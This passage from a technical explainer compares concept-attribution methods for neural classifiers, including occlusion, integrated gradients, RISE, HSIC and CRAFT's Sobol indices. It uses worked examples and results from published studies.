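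HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the output. It draws N masks of zeros and ones and computes a logit for each. For concept i, a table K records how similar each pair of masks is in its treatment of that concept, and a table L records how similar their logits are. The score is

Tr(KHLH) ÷ (N − 1)²

where H subtracts the averages and Tr adds up the diagonal. The score is high when masks that treat the concept alike also tend to have similar logits. If one measures similarity by simply multiplying the two values, the score reduces to the squared covariance between the mask entry and the logit. Other measures can also pick up a concept that raises the logit in some combinations and lowers it in others. Like VarGrad, HSIC has no sign, so a concept that counts against the class can rank as high as one that counts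 for it.

CRAFT's Sobol indices also use random masks, but they divide up the variance of the logit. The other estimators compare as follows for one image and 25 concepts.

| Estimator | Passes through g | Can the score be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 30 forward, 30 backward | Yes |
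| SmoothGrad | 30 forward, 30 backward | Yes |
| VarGrad | 30 forward, 30 backward | No |
| Occlusion | 26 forward | Yes |
| RISE | One forward per mask | Yes, but its neutral value is the average logit |
| HSIC | One forward per mask | No |

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the concepts, so the gradient methods need no extra passes when the bank grows. Occlusion needs one pass for each concept, plus one for the unchanged image, but it can skip concepts whose coefficient is zero. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so integrated gradients takes three or four times as long as occlusion here. Fel and colleagues don't give the number of masks for RISE or HSIC. Computing time hardly matters at the last layer, where g is one weighted sum. It matters more when g contains half the network or when someone wants scores for a million images.

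### Concepts that work together or replace each other

The estimators give different results when the effect of one concept depends on another. For example, the logit g = u₁u₂ + 0.5u₃ equals 1.5 at u = (1, 1, 1). The first two concepts might be a head and fur, which raise the logit only when they occur together, while the third adds 0.5 by itself.

Removing either the first or the second concept makes the product zero and lowers the logit by 1. Removing the third lowers it by 0.5. The slopes are u₂, u₁ and 0.5, so gradient times input gives the same scores as occlusion. For integrated gradients, all three coefficients equal α along the path, so the slopes are α, α and 0.5, and each averages 0.5.

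| Estimator | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Occlusion and gradient times input credit the full product to both concepts, so their scores add up to more than the logit. Integrated gradients divides the credit between the two concepts. Both results are defensible. Removing only the head lowers the logit twice as much as removing only the third concept, which matches the scores from the first two methods. But the scores of 1 for the head and the fur can't be read as shares of the logit, because the two concepts together contribute only 1.

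RISE agrees with integrated gradients in this case. When the masks keep each concept half the time, the average logit is 0.75 over the masks that keep concept 1, and it is the same for concept 2 and for concept 3. The average over all masks is 0.5.

Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the credit, and the equal split comes from choosing a straight path. Suppose the path instead raises u₁ from 0 to 1 before raising u₂. The slope for concept 1 is u₂, which is zero while u₁ rises, so concept 1 gets no credit and concept 2 gets the whole product. The scores are then (0, 1, 0.5), which still add up to 1.5.

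Redundant concepts cause the opposite problem. A classifier might recognize a St Bernard equally well by its head or its fur, as with g = max(u₁, u₂) at (1, 1). Removing either concept alone leaves the logit at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. A person who read only these scores might conclude that neither feature mattered, even though removing both would lower the logit to 0.

The gradient isn't defined when the two coefficients are tied, so the result depends on the software. Some implementations split the slope equally and others give all of it to one concept, so integrated gradients may return (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0), both of which satisfy completeness. A slight difference between the coefficients removes the ambiguity but makes the result look too certain. At (1, 0.9), integrated gradients gives the first concept 1 and the second 0, although the second could replace nearly all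 of the first. SmoothGrad does better because its noise of 0.1 often reverses their order. With many draws, it gives them about 0.76 and 0.24.

RISE also identifies both concepts as important at (1, 1). The logit is 1 whenever a mask keeps either one, compared with an average of 0.75 over all masks. Random masks help with redundancy because some remove both concepts at once. Checking every combination would take too much computation, since 25 concepts form about 33.5 million sets.

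### What an absent concept is worth

With NMF, zero is a natural baseline because coefficients can't be negative and a zero coefficient means that the image has none of the concept. Other baselines are also sensible, and the choice can change the concepts' ranking.

Relative to zero, the St Bernard's head contributes 7 and its fur 1.5. If typical St Bernard pictures have coefficients of 0.9 for the head and 0.2 for the fur, and occlusion replaces each coefficient with its typical value instead of zero, the head scores 7 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.7 and the fur 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.9, so the fur scores higher. The zero baseline explains why the image has a high St Bernard logit at all, while the typical baseline explains why its logit is higher than that of other St Bernards. The zero baseline is probably more useful for an astronaut labelled "shovel", but someone looking for what is unusual about one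 picture may prefer the typical baseline.

Another limitation of a zero baseline is that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give a concept a score of zero if its coefficient is zero. They therefore can't show that a classifier chose "St Bernard" partly because the image lacked something that would have pointed to another class, such as a barrel of water or snow.

*Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, uses a baseline that allows for this. Each concept has a detector for its presence, and the baseline is an artificial set of activations that puts every detector at its threshold. The scores explain the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's. In principle, a concept well below its threshold can then contribute as much as one well above it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also scores concepts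 in vision networks by the difference between their contributions in the image and in a baseline. A threshold baseline suits concepts with a clear boundary between present and absent. NMF coefficients have no such threshold, so using this baseline would require inventing one.

### Noisy slopes and unfamiliar activations

A slope describes g only very close to one point. When g spans many layers, the slope can change abruptly over short distances because small changes in the activations switch ReLUs on or off. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to work at the last layer. At earlier layers, their weights are averages of slopes that differ from image to image.

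Integrated gradients smooths out some of this noise but also picks up noise from the rest of its path. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for pixels in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. The straight path from a black image to a photograph brings in fine texture at the same rate as the main shapes, and networks can react erratically to faint texture. Their method instead decomposes the difference between the two images by singular value decomposition and brings in the largest components first. The scores remain complete, and the heatmaps have fewer stray specks. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument for this path concerns how well it preserves the image along the way and doesn't guarantee more faithful scores. The path through the concepts doesn't have to be straight either, but bringing them in in a different order would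 change how they share credit, as the product example showed.

Removing concepts avoids noisy gradients, but it may run g on activations unlike any in its training data, such as those for a dog's head without fur or background. If g behaves strangely on such an input, occlusion misattributes the effect to the importance of the missing concept. RISE and HSIC move further from the training data because a typical binary mask removes half the concepts. Integrated gradients also evaluates g on unfamiliar activations, including a point where every concept has almost vanished. Gradient times input is the least exposed to this problem because it evaluates g only at the rebuilt image, but it assumes that the gradient is constant.

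Replacing a coefficient with its average instead of zero is a milder change, but the resulting activations may still be unrealistic, because the average amount of fur may never occur with this head.

In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau and colleagues look for a set of last-layer units that is enough to secure the predicted class, whatever values the other units take. Their concepts are single units rather than factorized directions. To test a set, they fix its units at their values for the image, give every other unit the value in its range that is worst for the predicted class, and check that this class still scores higher than every other class. They start with all the units and remove units until no more can be removed without failing the check.

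Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, where both units are at 1 and can range from 0 to 1. Fixing x₁ alone keeps the lead at 0.5 or more, so x₂ can be dropped. Testing the units in the other order would drop x₁ instead. The method handles this redundancy by returning one sufficient set, which is better than calling both units unimportant but may hide the alternative. It also needs activations with an upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues use a sigmoid, which keeps values between 0 and 1, but the ReLU in most classifiers has no upper limit. The worst case also includes combinations of activations that no image would produce, so the set may contain more units than the network needs in practice.

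### Recent uses

Gradient times input has become a common choice because it takes little compute. *ConSim* (2025), which tests whether explanations help predict a classifier's answers, uses it for this reason and cites Fel and colleagues' result that it is optimal at the last layer.

Computation time matters more with sparse autoencoders, which may have tens of thousands of concepts. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30,000 concepts on the last layer of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They score each concept by its activation times the gradient, which they present as an approximation to setting the concept to zero. Their autoencoder allows only 64 active concepts per image, so removing each in turn would take 65 passes, including one with nothing removed. The gradient therefore saves much less computation than 30,000 concepts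 would suggest.

The last layer isn't always linear. CLIP's score, for example, is the cosine of the angle between an image vector and a text vector, so adding a concept changes both the direction and the length of the image vector. If the image vector already points towards the text vector, more of the same concept adds little. The gradient reflects this because it is computed at the image vector, whereas a fixed weight per concept does not. Dreyer and colleagues report that activation times gradient beat both fixed weights and integrated gradients in their removal tests.

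They then applied the method to a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image vectors to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Two of the most influential concepts were red and pink background hues, with average contributions of 4.9% and 2.8%. When the researchers altered the red colouring in the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Altering the images gives stronger evidence than deleting the concept inside the network, because the altered images go through the whole model.

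Other work uses the slope itself. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) represents an image as a graph of concepts and scores each one by adding up the absolute derivatives of the predicted class's probability, which discards their sign. Scores are also hard to compare between images, because a probability near 1 barely changes when the concepts do. *CENDRe* (2026) takes the gradient with respect to the original input, weights it by a mask for each concept, and averages it over noisy copies of the input to make the gradient less noisy, much as SmoothGrad does.

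Researchers still use integrated gradients when they have enough compute. Fel and colleagues chose it for their own analysis of classification strategies. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses it with a zero baseline and 10 concepts to compare what different vision networks have learned. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) apply it between two layers of small language models, so the output is a later concept's activation instead of a logit. They rank connections by the root mean square of the scores across samples, which discards the sign, and then cut the weakest.

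Two papers from October 2026 compare such scores with real interventions in language models and appear to disagree. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used gradients to predict the effect of removing single concepts in four combinations of language model and autoencoder. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between the concept's activation and the output were right in only 17–35%. Part of that gap arises because the fit uses only the last word, so it predicts no change for concepts that are active only earlier in the text.

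In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the concept that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both effects. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the point but adds little evidence.

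They also prove that statistics from ordinary inputs can't, in general, determine the effect of moving activations in a direction that those inputs never vary in. In their data, almost all of a typical edit lay outside the directions covered by the observed activations. This was close to inevitable, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and 11 points can cover no more than 10 dimensions. CRAFT's directions come from thousands of crops, so its edits are less likely to leave the observed directions altogether. The more likely problem is that its edits produce unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

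Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much worse results. They compared gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP on film reviews, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a concept over all possible orders of adding the concepts. When the function to explain was a small neural network, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings had no significant relation to the direction of the effects.

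The results most likely differ because the two teams explained different functions. Guo and colleagues took gradients through the language model itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained separate classifiers to predict sentiment from the autoencoder's concepts, scored the concepts for those classifiers, and then measured the effects in the language model. A concept can help a separate classifier without GPT-2 using it in the same way. Concept attribution for images is closer to what Guo and colleagues did, because g is part of the classifier under study. Even so, the agreement among the three methods is not reassuring, because they can all describe the wrong function equally well.

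In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the sentiment word from an emotional one, and checked whether the scores identified the concepts whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. A concept switched off by the deletion has an activation of zero, so any method that compares it with a baseline near zero will give it a score near zero.

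## Scoring concepts by variance with Sobol indices

Occlusion misses redundant concepts because it removes only one at a time. CRAFT's estimator weakens all the concepts at once, each by a random amount, and measures how much of the resulting variation in the logit involves each concept. This approach comes from sensitivity analysis, which physicists and economists use to find which inputs of a model affect its output most. Fel and colleagues used it in CRAFT to avoid the noisy gradients that TCAV relies on.

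For an image with coefficients u, CRAFT draws a mask M₁, …, M_k of independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It multiplies each coefficient by its mask entry, rebuilds the activations and runs g:

Y = g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ)

A mask entry of 1 leaves the concept unchanged, 0.3 reduces it to 30% of its strength, and 0 removes it. Applying many masks gives many values of the logit Y. If g doesn't depend on the grass behind the St Bernard, changing the grass entry never changes Y, so the grass accounts for none of the variance in Y and scores zero. A concept with a coefficient of zero also scores zero, as it does with occlusion.

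### Splitting the logit into separate effects

To divide the variance among the concepts, one first splits Y into terms, one for each set of concepts. This is the Hoeffding decomposition:

Y = g₀ + Σ gᵢ(Mᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) + …

- g₀ is the average of Y over all masks.
- gᵢ is the average of Y for a given value of Mᵢ, minus g₀.
- gᵢⱼ is the average of Y for given values of Mᵢ and Mⱼ, minus gᵢ, gⱼ and g₀.

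Larger sets follow the same pattern, so each term contains only what the smaller sets can't account for.

For the earlier product function, u₁u₂ + 0.5u₃ at (1, 1, 1), the logit is Y = M₁M₂ + 0.5M₃, and its average is 0.5. For a given M₁, the other two entries average ½, so Y averages ½M₁ + ¼. Subtracting 0.5 leaves ½(M₁ − ½) as the effect of concept 1 by itself. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and halving the number divides its variance by four, so the variance of this effect is 1/48, or 3/144.

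| Term | Formula | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | ½(M₁ − ½) | 3/144 | 0.3 |
| Concept 2 | ½(M₂ − ½) | 3/144 | 0.3 |
| Concept 3 | ½(M₃ − ½) | 3/144 | 0.3 |
| Concepts 1 and 2 together | (M₁ − ½)(M₂ − ½) | 1/144 | 0.1 |

All the other terms are zero, and the four variances add up to 10/144, the variance of Y.

The variances of the terms add up because the terms are uncorrelated. Every term except g₀ averages to zero over any mask entry it depends on. For any two different terms, at least one entry affects one term but not the other, so averaging their product over that entry gives zero. This argument needs the mask entries to be independent, since otherwise fixing one entry could shift the average of another.

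The Sobol index of a set of concepts is its term's share of the variance, and the indices of all the sets add up to 1. A single concept's index is called its first-order index and measures the concept's effect apart from any interaction.

### Total indices

A concept may matter mainly in combination with others, so CRAFT uses the total index, which adds up the indices of every set that contains the concept. The total index also has a second form, which is easier to compute:

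total index of concept i = average of Var(Y | all entries except Mᵢ) ÷ Var(Y)

We fix every mask entry except Mᵢ, measure the remaining variance of Y, and average that variance over the values of the fixed entries. Fixing these entries makes every term without Mᵢ constant, so the remaining variance comes only from terms that involve concept i.

| Function | Concept | Occlusion | First-order index | Total index |
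|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁u₂ + 0.5u₃ | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| max(u₁, u₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The difference between a concept's total and first-order indices measures its interactions with other concepts. Concept 3 has no interactions, so its two indices are equal. When the logit is the maximum of two redundant concepts, the random masks weaken both, and the logit depends on whichever remains stronger. Both concepts therefore get a total index of 0.6.

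The total indices add up to 1.1 for the product and 1.2 for the maximum, because an interaction counts once for each concept in it. The sum is 1 only when no concepts interact, so one can't read the total indices as separate shares of the variance.

At the last layer, a logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so concepts can't interact and the total index equals the first-order index. Fel and colleagues' published code for CRAFT explains a class logit. Interactions appear when g contains further non-linear layers, or when Y is a probability, because converting logits to probabilities isn't linear, as Bhusal and colleagues point out.

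### Estimating the indices

The Hoeffding decomposition has too many terms to compute one by one, but the second form of the total index doesn't require any of them. CRAFT estimates it with Jansen's estimator:

1. Draw two tables of mask entries, M and M′, each with N rows and k columns.
2. For each concept i, copy M and replace column i with column i of M′. Call the result M⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Multiply the coefficients u by each row of each table, rebuild the activations and run g. Row j of M gives the logit yⱼ, and row j of M⁽ⁱ⁾ gives yⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾.
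4. Compute V̂, the variance of the logits from M.
5. Estimate the total index of concept i as (1/2N) Σ (yⱼ − yⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)² ÷ V̂.

Row j of M and row j of M⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in the entry for concept i, so any difference between their logits comes from that concept. The factor of ½ is needed because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance.

For the product function, a row of M with the entries (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) gives a logit of 0.5. If the matching entry for concept 1 in M′ is 0.4, the swapped row is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) and the logit is 0.3. Half the squared difference between the two logits is 0.02. This quantity averages 1/36 over all possible rows, and dividing that average by the logit's variance, 10/144, gives concept 1's total index of 0.4.

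First-order indices come from comparing the outputs for M′ and M⁽ⁱ⁾, whose corresponding rows share only the entry for concept i. Half the average squared difference between these outputs estimates the variance that remains once Mᵢ is fixed. Subtracting this estimate from V̂ and dividing the result by V̂ gives the first-order index.

The procedure takes N(k + 2) passes through g. DEEL, a French research project, includes CRAFT in its Xplique software library and sets N to 32 by default. With 25 concepts, that comes to 32 × (25 + 2) = 864 passes, about 33 times as many as occlusion takes. Computing only the total indices takes 832 passes, because it doesn't require the runs on M′.

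With only 32 purely random rows, the estimate of 0.4 for the first concept in the product function would have a standard error of about 0.13, counting only the error in the squared differences. It could easily fall below the third concept's 0.3. CRAFT reduces this error by taking its masks from a Sobol sequence, which Ilya Sobol devised along with the indices. The sequence is a fixed list of points that covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws do. For reasonably smooth functions, averages over it converge faster, by an amount that depends on g.

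### The same estimator on pixels

The best evidence on the number of rows comes from an earlier paper, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, in which Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied the estimator to regions of the image instead of concepts. They divided each picture into an 11 × 11 grid, darkened each of the 121 squares by a random amount and ran the whole classifier. With 32 rows, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 passes per picture, about half the 8,000 they used for RISE.

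The scores were tested by removing pixels in order of importance and tracking how fast the class score fell, so a lower result is better. The result was 0.151 with 4 rows, 0.123 with 16 and 0.121 with 20, with no further improvement at 32. In Xplique's documentation for the pixel method, DEEL recommends 16, 32 or 64 rows and calls more "useless". DEEL also reports that using an estimator other than Jansen's makes little difference.

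A separate test compared the ranking of the regions after a given number of passes with the ranking after 10,000. On a 7 × 7 grid, the rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 passes, or about 20 rows, and 0.97 after 7,000. The figures for RISE were 0.65 and 0.73. So about 20 rows were enough to find the regions that matter most, but the full ranking took more rows to stabilize. Determining whether a concept ranks fourth or sixth probably takes more than 32 rows.

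The deletion results for 2,000 ImageNet pictures were as follows.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
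| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index beat RISE, the other random-mask method, on all four networks, but it beat integrated gradients on only one. RISE did better than the total index in the reverse test, which adds pixels to a grey picture in order of importance. On ResNet50V2, RISE scored 0.546 and the total index 0.370, where higher is better, and the gaps were similar on the other networks. Fel and colleagues give this test less weight because the first few pixels added to an almost empty picture largely determine the result. That is a fair point, but random masks also give the classifier pictures that are very different from the original.

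They present the better results of total indices over first-order indices as evidence that interactions matter. Interactions may explain some of the gap, but the first-order ranking did worse than a random order on two of the four networks, which suggests that noise also contributes. With 121 regions, most first-order indices must be close to zero, and Jansen's estimator computes each as a small difference between two much larger numbers. Occlusion did far worse than a random order on every network, which is hard to explain by missing interactions alone.

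### Neither direction nor size

Like VarGrad and HSIC, the total index has no sign. For g = u₁ − 2u₂ at (1, 1), the total indices are 0.2 and 0.8, so the concept that lowers the class score ranks first. If g is the score for "St Bernard", anyone who took the top-ranked concept as the classifier's main evidence for that class would be mistaking evidence against it for evidence in its favor.

The 2021 paper offers a signed version, which multiplies the total index by the sign of the occlusion score:

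total index × sign(g(u) − g(u with uᵢ = 0))

In this example the second concept gets −0.8. Fel and colleagues tested the signed version on pixels, with mixed results. They checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, using two networks and two photo collections, Pascal VOC and COCO. The signed version did better than the plain index in three of the four combinations, such as 89.8% against 87.7% for VGG16 on Pascal VOC, but worse in the fourth. They think it usually did better because these pictures often contain several kinds of object, and hiding the wrong object can change the class score more than hiding the right one. In the deletion test the signed version was worse on all four networks. They recommend it for pictures with several kinds of object and the plain index for pictures of a single object.

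When applied to concepts, the signed version can miss redundancy. For the maximum of two redundant concepts, both occlusion scores are zero, so the formula multiplies each total index of 0.6 by zero and loses the redundancy that the index had captured. A simple alternative would be to use the sign of the correlation between a concept's mask entries and the logit. That correlation is positive for both concepts here, and computing it needs no extra passes through g.

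Dividing by the total variance also discards the size of the effects. If every logit were a hundred times smaller, the indices would stay the same. An index of 0.4 may correspond to a change of several logit units in one image and a negligible change in another, so recording Var(Y) along with the indices is useful.

### Concepts that occur together

CRAFT draws the mask entries independently, so the Hoeffding decomposition holds regardless of how the concepts are distributed in real images. But the resulting combinations may be unrealistic, as with RISE and HSIC. For example, in 4% of the masks, the concept for a St Bernard's head keeps more than 80% of its strength while the concept for its fur keeps less than 20%.

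Using the natural variation of the coefficients across images instead of masks would avoid this, but Sobol indices don't work well when inputs depend on each other. Suppose the logit is u₁ + u₂ and the two coefficients are always equal. Either one determines the logit, so each has a first-order index of 1. Fixing one also fixes the other, so each has a total index of 0, whereas with independent inputs the total index is never smaller than the first-order index.

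Shapley effects are a sensitivity measure for dependent inputs. They are based on the share of the logit's variance that the coefficients of each set of concepts explain. A concept's Shapley effect is how much adding it increases this share, averaged over all orders of adding the concepts. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1. In the example, each concept gets ½. When the masks are independent, each interaction is divided equally among the concepts involved, so the effects for the product function are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3.

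In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues cite work by Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss on Shapley effects for correlated inputs, but they don't apply these effects to concepts. Neither do Bhusal and colleagues in FACE. The Shapley values that Xie and Al-Moubayed computed for concepts in a text model differ from Shapley effects because they divide up the output itself, not its variance. Shapley effects would take a lot of computation because they require explained variances for many sets of concepts. They also require a model of how the coefficients vary together, which one could perhaps estimate from the thousands of rows in U.

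They have a more serious drawback for explaining a classifier. If the logit is u₁, and u₂ always equals u₁, each concept gets ½ even though g doesn't use the second one. Grass could get credit for the label "St Bernard" because it appears behind the dogs. Independent masks give the unused concept zero, which is the right answer if the aim is to find out what g uses. The masks produce some unrealistic activations, but they keep a concept's importance separate from its presence.

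### Dimming is not removal

CRAFT's masks weaken concepts but almost never remove them. As a result, the total index can disagree with occlusion even when concepts don't interact. For the logit g = min(u₁, 1) + u₂ at u = (10, 1), removing either concept lowers g by 1. But the first concept has to lose more than 90% of its strength before g changes, so its total index is only about 0.27, against 0.73 for the second.

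Fel and colleagues consider gradual masks an advantage over the on-off masks in RISE because they explore g in finer detail. But switching to on-off masks that keep each concept half the time also changes the total indices for the product function, from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25.

Their experiments on text show how much the choice of masks can affect the results. They explained the predictions of two classifiers for film reviews, then deleted up to 20 words per text in order of importance. Since there is no obvious way to partly remove a word, they rounded each mask entry to 0 or 1, which removed about half the words at a time. Occlusion, which removes a single word, gave better results. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, occlusion scored 0.531 and the signed Sobol index 0.598, where lower is better. When they changed the masks to remove only 5% of the words on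 average, the signed index improved to 0.527. The sentiment of a review often depends on a few words, and deleting half the text tends to remove them. An equivalent test for concepts would draw mask entries closer to 1 and check whether the ranking changes.

### Ranking concepts in text

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) adapted CRAFT to text classifiers in *COCKATIEL*. Their main example is RoBERTa, a language model they trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. To make NMF possible, they added a ReLU inside the small network that turns RoBERTa's output into a label, and factorized the activations there. They used whole reviews or single sentences instead of image crops. They scored concepts as in CRAFT, with random masks, a quasi-random sequence and Jansen's estimator.

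To find out which words express a concept, they delete each word or clause in turn and record how much the concept's coefficient falls. They chose this method, called occlusion, partly because it did very well in the 2021 experiments on text.

On IMDB film reviews, three of RoBERTa's 20 concepts dominated the ranking for each label. Jourdan and colleagues named the positive ones "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and "good comedy or family movie", and gave the negative ones similar names. In an LSTM, an older and simpler type of network, only one concept per label stood out, covering positive or negative language in general. They conclude that the LSTM represents the reviews more crudely. That is plausible, but their LSTM example used 5 concepts instead of 20, which alone leaves less room for fine distinctions.

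One test of the ranking removed concepts in order of importance while tracking the model's output, then started with no concepts and added them in the same order. The test used ten sets of 10,000 reviews. The Sobol order beat a random order and did far better than its own reverse. This shows that the ranking contains information about the model, but the test included no other estimator, so it doesn't show that Sobol indices suit text better than occlusion or gradient times input.

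Another test used 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL's best matches had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 47, compared with 40.9 for the strongest competitor. Jourdan and colleagues used the same annotated reviews to pick the best-fitting concept for each aspect, which inflates the result. They also note that the test doesn't take importance into account, so it supports the extraction step but not the Sobol ranking.

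Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, used the ranking to reduce bias in a model's internal representations of text. Her method, TaCo, finds the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the representation, then removes them. Sobol indices don't show the direction of a concept's effect, but this matters little here because a concept that points towards either gender reveals the attribute.

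## Which estimators are optimal at the last layer

At the last layer, most of the estimators reduce to a short formula, because g multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. If w is the class's list of weights, the logit of the rebuilt activations is

y = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + u_k c_k + b, with cᵢ = vᵢ · w

The dot means to multiply two lists entry by entry and add the products. The result, cᵢ, is how much one unit of concept i adds to the logit. In the St Bernard example, the weights are (3, 2, 1, −1) and the head's direction is (2, 0, 1, 0), so c is 6 + 1 = 7.

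No term in this sum contains two concepts, so there are no joint effects to divide between concepts, and one concept can't substitute for another. Fel and colleagues (2023) used this to derive most of the formulas below and to prove that four estimators are optimal on three tests of importance scores.

### The estimators as formulas

The directional derivative of the logit with respect to uᵢ is cᵢ for every image. SmoothGrad also gives cᵢ because it averages this derivative over noisy copies. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the coefficient uᵢ, which gives the concept's contribution, uᵢcᵢ. Occlusion removes the concept's term from the sum and measures the drop in the logit, which is also uᵢcᵢ.

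Integrated gradients averages the slope over a path from zero and multiplies the average by uᵢ. The slope is constant at cᵢ, so the result should be uᵢcᵢ, but Fel and colleagues print ½uᵢcᵢ. They replace u with αu before differentiating, which introduces an extra factor of α that averages ½ over the path. Their own definition uses the slope at the point αu, which is still cᵢ.

Completeness confirms that the ½ is a slip. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proved that its scores are complete, so the scores for the St Bernard must add up to 8.5. The contributions of 7, 1.5 and 0 do, but halving them gives only 4.25. The slip doesn't affect any ranking, but it would mislead someone who read the scores as logit units.

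RISE keeps concept i in full and, on average, half of every other concept. Its score is

b + ½(Σuⱼcⱼ + uᵢcᵢ)

Only the last term differs between concepts, so RISE ranks them by contribution too.

The paper has no formula for the total Sobol index, but the derivation is short. The masked logit is ΣMⱼuⱼcⱼ + b. The mask entries are independent and each has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the logit is Σ(uⱼcⱼ)²/12. If every entry except Mᵢ is fixed, the remaining variance is (uᵢcᵢ)²/12. Dividing one by the other gives

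total Sobol index of concept i = (uᵢcᵢ)² ÷ Σ(uⱼcⱼ)²

The 1/12 cancels out, so on-off masks would give the same indices as gradual ones here, though not when concepts interact. By default, CRAFT uses 864 passes through g to estimate indices that a few multiplications give exactly here.

HSIC also squares the contribution if it measures similarity by multiplying values. The covariance between an on-off mask entry and the logit is uᵢcᵢ/4, so the score is (uᵢcᵢ)²/16. Other similarity measures don't give such a simple formula.

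The following table applies the formulas to an invented image with four concepts, where u = (2, 1, 4, 0.5), c = (1.5, 2, −1, 0.4) and b = 0. The logit is 1.2.

| Estimator | Formula | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | uᵢcᵢ | 3 | 2 | −4 | 0.2 |
| RISE | b + ½(Σuⱼcⱼ + uᵢcᵢ) | 2.1 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.7 |
| Directional derivative, SmoothGrad | cᵢ | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.4 |
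| TCAV | 1 if cᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | (uᵢcᵢ)² ÷ Σ(uⱼcⱼ)² | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| HSIC (products) | (uᵢcᵢ)² ÷ 16 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0025 |

Concept 3 lowers the class score more than any other concept raises it. It ranks first by Sobol index and last by contribution.

The directional derivative puts concept 2 ahead of concept 1 because it ignores how much of each is present. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two investments in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. After ten years, each dollar in the first returns $1.05 and each dollar in the second returns $10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these slopes. But if the investor put in $100,000 and $1,000 respectively, the first investment produced $105,000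 of the final $115,000, which the slopes don't show. An explanation of why an image got its label usually needs each concept's total contribution, not its slope.

### Adding the largest term first

The three tests change the coefficients and measure the logit. C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts one at a time, most important first, so a good ranking makes the logit rise early. (The main text of the 2023 paper describes adding concepts in order of increasing importance, but its proof adds the most important first.) C-Deletion starts with the full image and sets coefficients to zero in the same order as C-Insertion, so a good ranking makes the logit fall early. C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of each set's scores.

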